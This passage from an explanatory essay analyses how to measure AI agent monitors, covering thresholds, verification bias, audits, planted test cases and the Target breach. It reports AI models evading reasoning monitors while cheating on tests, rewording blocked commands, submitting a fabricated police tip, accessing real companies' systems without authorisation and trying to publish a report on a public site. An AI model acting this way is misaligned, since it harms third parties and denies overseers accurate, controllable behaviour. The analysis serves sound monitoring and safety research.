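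IT Brief Australia reports that in the first five months, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

An alert count alone gives neither recall nor precision. If the monitor read 20 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts would be one in 20,000. That rate could come from a good monitor and well-behaved agents, or from a monitor that missed most of the misbehaviour. The number of alerts also depends on where OpenAI set the threshold between low and moderate severity. The lack of alerts at the highest severity level is evidence against scheming only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised scheming.

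OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is some evidence of recall because the reports came from outside the monitor, but its strength depends on how many there were. If there were 20, flagging all of them would be compatible with a true recall as low as 86%. Employees are also most likely to report obvious behaviour, which is probably easy for the monitor to detect too.

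By July, OpenAI had a faster response for one model that works for hours or days at a time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole trajectory while the agent is working, so it can act on a series of steps that each look harmless. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less often "without weakening the safeguards". OpenAI doesn't say whether it raised the threshold or improved the detector. The difference matters to users because a higher threshold would normally let more harmful trajectories through.

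OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the agent had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it could run. That rating is reasonable if it describes the damage done, but the miss is more worrying as a test of detection, because the next such command might not time out.

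OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a layered system intended to let people intervene before an incident escalates. Layer 0 consists of probes on the model's internal activity, layer 1 is a reviewer model, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation. The layers gather evidence with increasing effort, and people then decide how to respond.

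Layering saves money if cheap layers read everything and expensive ones read only what the cheap ones flag, as in auto mode's two stages. But later layers can't recover a case that an earlier one dropped. If each of four layers passed on 90% of the harmful cases it received, only 66% would reach a person, so the best layer's recall would overstate the recall of the whole system. An operator would need to know what share of harmful cases reach a person and how long they take to get there, because an alert that arrives after the damage is done counts as a detection but comes too late for anyone to intervene.

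OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it. Like employee reports, recorded incidents include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Audits can find other kinds of misbehaviour if they include traffic that no layer flagged.

Figures from one generation of agents may not apply to the next. In a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models and warns that further declines would significantly reduce its confidence that it can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

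### Code changes that skip human review

Meta uses a risk score to find code changes that are safe enough to skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. A statistical model, the Diff Risk Score, ranks every proposed change by how likely it is to cause a production incident (a fault in Meta's live services). Changes with a low enough score still have to pass other checks, including, for most of them, a review by a language model, which must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Simple, fully specified transformations can skip these checks if someone has approved the transformation itself.

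Meta separates the score from its uses more clearly than most companies do. About 20 features rely on the same score, including one that decides which changes can go ahead during a code freeze. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify for RADAR. In some parts of the company, the limit is 20% for most automated sources and 50% for those with a good safety record. Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. The response also varies, since a change written by a person can go live immediately and get a human review later, but only changes that meet stricter criteria skip human review.

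Adams and colleagues give one figure for detection. They say the risk score might, for example, flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. That corresponds to a modest d′ of about 1.5. A score with that d′ would have to flag about 40% of all changes to catch 90% of those that cause incidents.

The headline figures look far better, as one would expect from a system that selects the changes that seem safest. RADAR had reviewed over 535,000 changes, which caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Engineers had to revert (undo) them a third as often. The table shows what a score with a d′ of 1.5 would achieve by itself if incidents are rare and the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width.

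| Changes that skip review | Share of all incident-causing changes among them | Incident rate compared with the remaining changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safest 5% | 0.07% | 1/70 |
| Safest 25% | 1.4% | 1/24 |
| Safest 50% | 6% | 1/15 |

A fairly weak detector with a strict threshold could therefore produce a ratio of one-fiftieth, even without RADAR's other checks. An even cruder rule could produce a lower ratio. If Meta let only changes to code comments skip review, those changes would have an incident rate close to zero, but the rule would be useless for finding the dangerous changes among the rest. Measuring detection requires knowing what share of all incident-causing changes the system sent to people, and how many harmless changes it sent with them.

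The low incident rate is good evidence that the *disposition*, letting some changes skip review, is safe, which is what Meta most needs to know. If those changes rarely cause incidents, the score's inability to pick out the worst of the others doesn't matter much, because people review those anyway. Experts at Meta also examined the incidents and, as far as the paper's brief footnote makes clear, judged that human reviewers wouldn't have caught any of them. This is closer to the right comparison, between skipping review and having it, but it relies on people guessing what a reviewer would have noticed. Sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers would be a stronger test.

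Meta later relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased the number of automatic approvals without making the system less safe. Readers can't check this from the published figures, because the paper reports the approval rate only after the threshold was relaxed (60.31%) and the incident ratio only for all 535,000 changes together. In the table's example, relaxing the threshold in the same way would raise the share of incident-causing changes that skip review from 1.4% to 6%. The newly eligible changes would be more than three times as likely to cause an incident as those that already qualified. A pooled ratio could easily hide that increase, particularly if most of the changes came from before the threshold was relaxed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes to RADAR at random and that other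 rules may have changed at the same time.

Other teams are adopting similar systems. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve changes by its own maintainers. Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) describes a classifier at Anthropic that decides whether a change to Claude Code needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team tries to reduce the time people spend on reviews, and treats a rise in reverts or incidents as a sign that it has cut that time too much.

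Between June and September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. With exactly twice as many changes and a 40% lower share, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before, so the total burden of reverts may have stayed about the same. The lower share is an encouraging sign for the whole process, but it doesn't measure the classifier's effect. Tests, AI code review, gradual releases or a shift towards smaller and easier changes could also have lowered the share.

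## How the disposition decides what can be learned about detection

A monitor scores every action it receives, but people check only some of those scores, and the disposition largely determines which ones. If the system sends an action to a reviewer, the reviewer labels it harmful or harmless. If the system lets the action run without review, the team usually gets no label. If the system blocks the action, nobody sees what it would have done. A team that changes a threshold can therefore lose much of what it knew about how accurate the scores are, even though the scores themselves stay the same.

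In the theory section's example, 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful. If the system sends every action that the monitor scores at 2 or higher to review, reviewers read 2,357 actions and find 84 harmful ones, so the team knows that precision is 3.6%. The team doesn't know recall, because that depends on how many of the 97,643 unread actions are harmful. The actual number is 16, but the team's records would be the same if it were 160.

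Now suppose the team raises the threshold to 3 to save time. Reviewers read only 185 actions, and precision rises to 27%. The 34 harmful actions that score between 2 and 3 no longer get labels, so the team loses the evidence it would need to tell whether raising the threshold was a mistake.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers often judge a cheap test by comparing it with a definitive one, such as a biopsy. But doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients whose cheap test was positive, which distorts the comparison. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

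The same thing happens with a monitor. Suppose reviewers read all 2,357 flagged actions and 20,000 unflagged ones chosen at random, and find 3 harmful actions in the random sample. If the team used only the reviewed actions, it would calculate a recall of 97% (84 of 87) and a false positive rate of 10% (2,273 of 22,270). The true figures are 84% and 2.3%. Both estimates are too high because reviewers read every flagged action but only a fifth of the others.

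The distortion resembles a change of threshold. The uncorrected rates put the monitor's discrimination (d′) at about 3.1, close to the true value of 3, but they would lead the team to think the monitor's threshold was much more lenient than it is.

The correction estimates the share of harmful actions separately among flagged and unflagged items, and then applies each share to the whole group:

recall = (F × precision) / (F × precision + U × m)

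F is the number of flagged actions, U is the number of unflagged ones, and m is the share of reviewed unflagged actions that are harmful. Here m is 3 in 20,000, which implies about 15 missed harmful actions and a recall of 85%.

The correction works only if reviewers chose which actions to read by the monitor's result and otherwise at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if other information about the patient also influences who gets the definitive test, even the initial test's predictive values (in a monitor, precision and its counterpart for unflagged items) become unreliable. For example, suppose reviewers read only 50 unflagged actions, all because users had complained about them, and found 5 harmful. The formula would apply that 10% rate to all 97,643 unflagged actions and give an estimate of nearly 9,800 misses. Complaints are worth investigating,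 but the team should leave the results of those reviews out of this calculation.

### What a block hides

When the system blocks an action, no amount of review time can reveal what the action would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) discusses the same difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes come from defendants judges already considered fairly safe.

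The problem is less severe for AI agents in one respect, because a reviewer can often tell from the record that a blocked command was unauthorised without seeing it run. If the user asked the agent to correct a typo and it tried to delete a database, the command was clearly unauthorised. But a block also cuts the record short. If an agent planned to copy confidential files in ten small steps and the system blocked the second, the reviewer sees an agent that read one file and tried to read another. The reviewer also cannot easily tell how much damage a blocked command would have done, or whether the user would have minded.

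Lakkaraju and colleagues' method relies on differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have held, which reveals outcomes missing from the strict judge's records. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use cases where experts agree, treating that agreement as a sign that the experts are right.

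Neither approach is much help with a threshold written in code. If the system blocks at 3, it blocks every action that scores 3.1 in every session, so there are no lenient decisions to learn from. Taking this consistency as evidence that the monitor is right would assume what the team wants to test. Two organisations with similar agents and different thresholds could learn from each other's records, but an organisation working alone has to vary its own decisions.

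### Letting some flagged items through

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, describes a model that the payment company Stripe used to score card payments for fraud and block those scoring above 50. A year later, the team trained and tested a new model in the same way on newer data, and its ROC curve was much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the first model having blocked the examples of fraud that the new model needed to learn from, rather than to fraudsters adapting.

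To fix this, Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked. In Manapat's example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. Stripe allows 5% of them, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each one represents 20 similar payments, so the model must have flagged about 80,000 fraudulent payments. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Counting only the fraud that went through would give 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%. Blocking therefore makes recall look too low in this case, the opposite of the error that comes from reviewing mainly flagged items.

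A refinement is to let more payments through just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with scores near 100. Each payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of going through. Stripe can use the same weighted records to test any other threshold, including one it never used. Manapat suggests treating the fraud this allows as a budget, for example $10,000 a month.

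Letting a random share of flagged transactions go ahead works for card payments because the loss from each one is limited and someone can repay it. An AI company should not let a random 5% of flagged database deletions go ahead. It could do so for flagged actions that would be easy to undo, such as edits to files that have a backup, but the results would then apply only to actions of that kind.

Stripe also had far more flagged items than most operators of AI agents. In the running example, blocking at 3 stops 185 actions, so releasing 5% would show the team about nine outcomes, two or three of them harmful. A person could read all 185 blocked actions in about 15 hours and learn more. Random release is mainly useful when there are many flagged actions, each one is minor, and they are hard to judge without seeing what happens.

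As in a gradual rollout, the random draw should apply to a whole session. Manapat points out that a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times, so the attempts aren't independent and Stripe should allow or block all of them.

### Auditing what the monitor passed

Released flags provide information about actions above the threshold. To find out what the monitor misses, people have to read some of the actions below the threshold.

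The simplest way is a random audit. If reviewers read 2,000 of the 97,643 unflagged actions, there is a 72% chance that they will find no harmful ones. When a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 2,000 items that is 0.15%, so even if the reviewers find nothing, the monitor could have missed as many as 146 harmful actions, and its recall could be as low as 36.5% (84 of 230). At five minutes per action, the audit would take 167 hours, and the team still couldn't tell a nearly perfect monitor from one that misses most harm.

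The team could instead read 2,000 actions from the band just below the threshold, with scores from 1 to 2. About 14 of the 16 missed actions are among the 13,591 in that band, so reviewers should find about two. To combine samples from several bands, multiply the number of harmful actions found in each band by the number of actions in the band, divide by the number reviewed, and add up the results:

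estimated harmful actions = Σ (N_b / n_b) × h_b

N_b is the number of actions in band b, n_b is the number that reviewers read, and h_b is the number they found harmful. The factor N_b / n_b is the weight Stripe uses, which is one divided by the chance that an item gets a label. The table adds a second sample of 2,000 from the lowest band.

| Score | Actions | Reviewed | Harmful found | Weight | Estimated harmful |
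|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and above | 2,357 | 2,357 | 84 | 1 | 84 |
| 1 to 2 | 13,591 | 2,000 | 2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Below 1 | 84,052 | 2,000 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

The total is 97.6, so estimated recall is 84 divided by 97.6, or 86%, close to the true 84%. But this estimate is uncertain, because finding two harmful actions in the middle band is compatible with anything from about 2 to 49 in the whole band. There is also about a 5% chance that reviewers would find a single harmful action in the lowest band, which would add 42 to the total and cut estimated recall to 60%. Stripe had this problem when it let through one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, because a single such payment could shift its weighted 90-day estimates by a large amount.

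Auditing near the threshold finds more misses only if the monitor gives missed harms higher scores than ordinary actions. The example assumes this, but in about half of the failures examined in *Back to Basics*, the monitor hadn't detected the harm at all. Such actions could score anywhere, and an audit confined to the middle band would miss most of them. After 2,000 reviews that found no harm, the lowest band could still contain up to 126 harmful actions. Some reviews therefore have to cover that band, ideally the actions that could do the most damage. A team might read every unflagged command that changed a production database and only one in a thousand of those that ran tests. The same formula applies as long as the team records each action's chance of selection.

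Audits don't change what agents are allowed to do, so they add no risk of damage. But they don't prevent damage either, and reviewers have to read code and messages that users may regard as private.

A team can also look for misses with a method that doesn't depend on the monitor. OpenAI describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' reactions, including subtle signs of dissatisfaction that users may not connect to a fault. If the monitor had flagged only half of the incidents found this way, its recall would clearly be a problem. Flagging all of them would be weaker evidence of good recall, because users don't react to a leak they never hear about.

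### Planted cases and log-only runs

Because random audits find so few harmful actions, a team may prefer to plant its own. If it plants 200 harmful test actions and the monitor flags 168, recall on those cases is 84%, with a 95% interval of about 78 to 88%. This estimate is much more precise than one from a random audit of 2,000 actions, and the team already knows which cases are harmful.

Planted cases may not resemble the harms agents actually cause. According to UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, teaching material on medical research, studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately often include too many clear-cut cases. If the planted actions had an average score of 4 instead of 3, the monitor would catch 98% of them at a threshold of 2, and the team would greatly overestimate the monitor's recall on real harm. The team also can't use planted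 cases to measure the base rate or precision on real traffic, because it decides how many to plant.

Planted cases that are too easy can still reveal changes in detection. If the monitor caught 168 of the 200 last month and catches 120 of the same cases now, something has gone wrong with the detector or with the information it receives. Planted cases can also test the human reviewers and every step between the detector and them.

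Tests that plant dangerous commands are unsafe if those commands could run. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving the dangerous command had no effect. A team that plants a real deletion command and relies on the monitor to stop it could lose its own data if the monitor fails.

A log-only run solves missing outcomes more completely than random release, because the system lets every flagged action proceed. It can provide good estimates of precision and of how many actions a threshold would have blocked, but estimating recall also requires people to audit the unflagged actions. A log-only run is unsafe wherever the monitor is the last protection against irreversible damage.

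The usual compromise is to run a new detector in log-only mode while the old one continues to block. This is much safer, but nobody sees what the actions blocked by the old detector would have caused. If a team judged both detectors by the incidents that occurred, the new one would get no credit for recognising harm that the old one prevented. Reviewers should therefore also label the blocked actions, at least where they can do so from the record.

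### Comparing two groups of flagged sessions

As part of its case for making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database rated 7 for severity, and leaking a company's entire source code rated 10.

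Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level and concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

But these percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they are closer to the pipeline's precision in each group than to the rate of harm. Estimating the rate of harm among all sessions also requires knowing how often the pipeline flags a session, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose it flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. In every 100,000 sessions of each kind, it would then flag 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Auto mode looks worse whenever the pipeline flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual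 ones.

The flag rates might differ partly because auto mode sessions can run longer without a person, which gives trivial events more chances to trigger a flag. Anthropic doesn't explain what makes the pipeline flag a session, but if a blocked command counted as a reason for review, every session in which auto mode had prevented harm would join the flagged group, and the share of harmful sessions in that group would fall. The pipeline may also miss different kinds of harm in the two groups. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve commands themselves.

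Some of these differences could make auto mode look worse than it is. A longer session has more opportunities for serious harm as well as for trivial flags, so a lower share of harmful sessions may understate auto mode's advantage. The comparison is therefore modest evidence for auto mode, weaker than the experiment in which auto mode and human testers judged the same commands. A random sample of all sessions in each mode, graded in the same way, would be much better evidence. Since a model does the grading, Anthropic could grade a large sample, though people would need to check the grader for errors because serious harm is rare.

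### How agents change the data after a block

All of these estimates treat the agent's actions as fixed, but a block affects what the agent does next. Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user, but sometimes an agent that can't proceed finds a worse way. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it. The monitor hadn't caused the first upload to fail, but a block could have the same effect. The monitor would then catch a harmful action that the system had helped cause.

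Retries can also make the usual measures misleading. Suppose the system blocks at a threshold of 3, which stops 50 of the 100 harmful actions. If each of those 50 agents rewords its command once, and the monitor scores the new version independently, 25 of the new attempts get through. The monitor has now stopped 75 of 150 harmful commands, so recall per command is still 50%, but 75 of the 100 agents have succeeded. Scores for similar commands aren't independent in practice, so the effect may be smaller, unless agents find wordings that look more innocent.

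Harmless retries affect precision instead. If each of the 135 wrong blocks led to an identical second attempt and a second block, while the harmful agents gave up, precision would fall from 27% to 16% with the same detector. To avoid both problems, the team can link repeated attempts at the same goal, measure the detector on first attempts, and separately measure how many goals the system eventually stopped.

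Ending a session after a few denials also removes data. The sessions with the most flags contribute the fewest later actions, so the records come increasingly from agents that the monitor rarely flags. If developers train the next monitor on those records, its training data will contain little of the behaviour it is most important to detect, as happened with Stripe's second model.

### Using flags in training

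Developers can also use a monitor's flags to train the agent, for example by giving it a lower reward whenever the monitor flags its reasoning. This disposition can damage detection more than any other, because it rewards the agent for hiding signs of misbehaviour from the monitor. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that penalising a model for suspicious thoughts can teach it to leave them out of its written reasoning while still misbehaving.

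Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on programming tasks, rewarding it for passing the tests it could see and for evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They then chose a version that often cheated and concealed it. It cheated on 86.3% of tasks. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating and flagged 2.9% of the other solutions, which gives a d′ of about −0.3, slightly worse than guessing.

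Reviewing only the flagged solutions would not have revealed this. The monitor flagged about 1.6% of all solutions, and about three-quarters of those flags were correct. A team with only these figures might have concluded that its monitor was precise and its model rarely cheated.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with further training. They rewarded the model for reasoning that made its answer easier to predict, without using labels of good and bad behaviour or any feedback from the monitor. To discourage the model from inventing a private code, they also penalised it for changing which answers followed from a given piece of reasoning.

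| Model | Tasks with cheating | Recall | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | −0.3 |
| Repaired, without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 1.0 |
| Repaired, with the penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 1.4 |

The d′ values are calculated from the average rates. The version without the penalty had higher recall but many more false alarms, and the monitor was better at telling cheating from honest work when the training included the penalty. With the penalty, recall rose from 1.4% before the repair to 37.4%, while precision barely changed, at about 78%. The repaired model still hid most of its remaining cheating from the monitor. A 7-billion-parameter model that researchers deliberately trained to deceive may also be a poor guide to larger models.

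Developers can apply this kind of pressure by accident. In 2026, OpenAI searched its past training with a new automated system and found that, despite its policy against doing so, it had graded the reasoning of some models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear evidence that monitors had become less able to read these models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept the policy and is working on better ways to prevent such accidents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, its October 2026 account of monitoring its own agents, covers avoiding incentives for obfuscation and evasion.

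Developers can follow this policy and still act on what a monitor finds. If flags show that an agent passes a programming task by editing the tests, developers can make the tests read-only. That removes the opportunity to cheat without rewarding the agent for hiding its intentions. They can also keep one monitor out of training and use it only for measurement, although an agent that learns to evade one monitor may also evade others that read the same text.

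Reasoning may become harder to monitor even if nobody grades it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two indirect signs of this: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better in their initial training did better without written reasoning, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. An operator who replaces the agent but keeps the same monitor and threshold therefore needs to measure recall again, using cases that the monitor didn't select.

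## Case reports: missed, noticed but not acted on, wrongly acted on

People learn of some incidents through a complaint, a call from the authorities or a search of old logs. The monitor didn't select these cases, so they can reveal faults that don't appear in its own records. The system may have missed a harmful action, noticed it but not acted in time, or acted against something harmless.

Fixing a miss means changing the monitor's inputs or how it scores them. When an alert was raised but not acted on, the fix is to change how the system responds to alerts, and a better detector might not help at all. A wrong block can come from detection or response, because the monitor may have given harmless work a high score or the threshold may be too low for such a severe response.

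### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on fetching web pages.

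On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test that consisted of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages had a Philadelphia police form asking for tips about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

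Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (its report gives 8 October). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay had two parts with different causes. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it, so a rule requiring it to notify outsiders within a day of finding the tip would have shortened the total only from 81 days to 73.

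The logs contained the run, so recording had worked. Any of several later steps could have failed, and each would have left a different trace:

| What failed | What the stored record would contain | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The run, but no score | Send such runs to the monitor |
| Detection | A low score | Give the monitor more information or a better definition of a violation |
| Threshold | A score just below the threshold | Lower the threshold |
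| Review time | A flag that nobody had opened | Add reviewers or send them fewer flags |

Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a score or a flag for this run, so a review backlog is a less likely explanation. The best guess is that the run wasn't monitored. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had extended its offline monitoring, which reads records after the work is done, to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Much of that use therefore had no such monitoring in July. The extension may be how Anthropic found the tip four weeks later, though a test of a small model like Haiku might not count as frontier use.

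Detection could also have failed because the rules were incomplete. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and any destructive submission, but not form submissions in general. A monitor that compared the run with those instructions could have failed to flag it, unless it classified an invented murder tip as destructive. Lowering the threshold would be a poor fix, because the monitor would still be applying the wrong definition of a violation.

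Anthropic's main fix was to turn off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This limits what agents can do but doesn't change the detector. Anthropic also built a tool that blocked all of the described cases in tests, which changes both what is detected and what the system does about it. If the tool's developers knew those cases while building it, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle the next kind of misbehaviour. Apollo Research's test of auto mode was better designed because it used attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

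More offline monitoring could have reduced the 72 days to one or two, but only a hold before the model submitted the form could have prevented the tip.

Fortune reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police found it in their records only after Anthropic had told them. The filter rightly kept a worthless tip away from detectives, but it also made it unlikely that anyone at the receiving end would notice the tip and complain. Any early discovery would have had to come from Anthropic.

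### The transcripts that the first search left out

An earlier set of incidents at Anthropic is a clearer case of failed coverage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. All four happened during hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

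Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The AI agent it had used to find relevant transcripts missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Changing the scan's threshold would not have found that incident, because the scan did not include its transcript.

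To fix this, a wider scan covered about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. A first stage that used little compute searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known cases is reassuring but weak evidence of recall, because true recall could still be as low as 47%.

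The wider scan also looked for only one kind of harm, break-ins. Anthropic published its result on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the Philadelphia tip. Even if that run was among the 481 million, the scan could have correctly reported no break-in. Anyone reporting coverage figures therefore needs to state which harm the monitor was looking for.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

In late 2013, thieves stole the financial or personal information of as many as 110 million customers of Target, an American retail chain. They entered the network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor, put software on the tills that copied card data, and installed other software on a server to send the data out. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the committee's majority staff, reconstructs what Target's defences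 did:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 28 November | Symantec's antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | The thieves install the software for sending data out, and FireEye, a second detection system, raises urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2 December | Stolen data begins to leave the network; FireEye raises further alerts when the thieves update their software around midnight |
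| 12 December | The Department of Justice contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

According to press reports that the staff relied on, FireEye raised an alert each time the attackers installed malware. Target's security team didn't react to the alerts, and it had not allowed FireEye to delete malware automatically. Target officials later testified that they didn't know about the breach until the Department of Justice called. FireEye had detected the malware about two days before any data left, so even a detector with perfect recall would have made no difference.

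The staff report suggests two repairs, automatic deletion or following up on the alerts, and both change the disposition. Automatic deletion could have interrupted sales by wrongly removing a program from a server, and the first FireEye alerts came on the Saturday after Thanksgiving, during one of the busiest shopping weekends of the year. Leaving the decision to a person was reasonable, provided that someone actually made it. A system could also have blocked the server from connecting to outside addresses until someone had checked it. That would have stopped the theft and been easy to undo.

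The staff also suggest that the team may have mistaken the alerts for false positives if the system raised alarms often, which is plausible given experiments on people who receive alerts. The wording was also unhelpful, because the alert had the generic name "malware.binary" even though FireEye had reportedly decoded the addresses to which the stolen data was going. Putting those addresses in the alert's first line would have given an analyst a better reason to investigate, without any change to the detector.

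Target could also have paged someone whenever Symantec and FireEye both raised alerts on the same server within two days. If harmless activity rarely triggers both, the combination is much stronger evidence of an attack than either alert alone. This rule would have required no change to either detector, and would have produced far fewer pages than a rule that paged someone for every alert.

The staff report also suggests measures that would have made the theft harder even if no one was reading the alerts. Target could have required contractors to use a second proof of identity, or allowed uploads only to approved servers. A sandbox similarly limits an AI agent when its monitor fails.

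### Acting against harmless work

A system that can't distinguish harmful work from harmless work may have to stop both. After its models' break-ins, Anthropic paused training for several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, where models learn by trial and error. Much of the work it stopped was presumably harmless. During the pause, it built a classifier for those environments, then resumed most of the training. Some environments stayed paused until people could review them, and others until a new version of the classifier was ready.

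The pause applied to every high-risk environment, and the classifier allowed Anthropic to narrow it. The modular pipeline that Kudum and colleagues tested similarly rejected every patch, because no score was strong enough evidence to justify an approval. In both cases, relaxing the rule without a better detector would have let harmful items through along with harmless ones. Lifting Anthropic's ban on live internet access also depends on better detection. Until monitoring improves, every harmless evaluation that needs the web has to move offline or stop.

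Wrong flags don't have to lead to wrong actions. Anthropic's first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, nearly all of which contained no serious break-in, but a flag only led Claude to read the transcript. If a person had spent five minutes reviewing each one, it would have taken about 770,000 hours.

Wrong blocks are harder to fix when a reviewer model returns only "block" or "allow", as Codex Auto-review does according to OpenAI's documentation. Suppose a team rewrites such a reviewer's prompt and users complain that it now blocks routine work. The new prompt may have made the reviewer more cautious, worse at judging, or both. The team can't tell which from the verdicts alone, and it has no threshold to adjust. It can keep editing the prompt, but the only fix with a known effect is to restore the old one.

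That can mean discarding an improvement. In the example from the theory section, a monitor with a d′ of 3 and a threshold of 3 blocks 50 of 100 harmful actions and 135 harmless ones. If a new prompt raises the average score of harmless actions from 0 to 1 and that of harmful ones from 3 to 4.5, the detector improves to a d′ of 3.5, but wrong blocks rise to 2,273 at the same threshold.

| Prompt and threshold | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
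|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, threshold 3 | 50 | 135 |
| New prompt, threshold 3 | 93 | 2,273 |
| New prompt, threshold 4 | 69 | 135 |

A team with scores could keep the new prompt and raise the threshold to 4. The system would then stop 19 more harmful actions than before, with no more wrong blocks. A team with only verdicts would see only the first two rows and probably choose the first. Restoring the old prompt is still a sensible emergency measure for either team, because it is quick and the team already knows how that prompt behaves.

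### Selection, hindsight and missing denominators

Case reports are a biased sample of what monitoring systems do. The online catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, so it excludes agents that a monitor wrongly stopped. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, but this share is not a reliable estimate of how often overreaching agents deceive, because deceptive incidents may be more likely to be written up or less likely to come to light.

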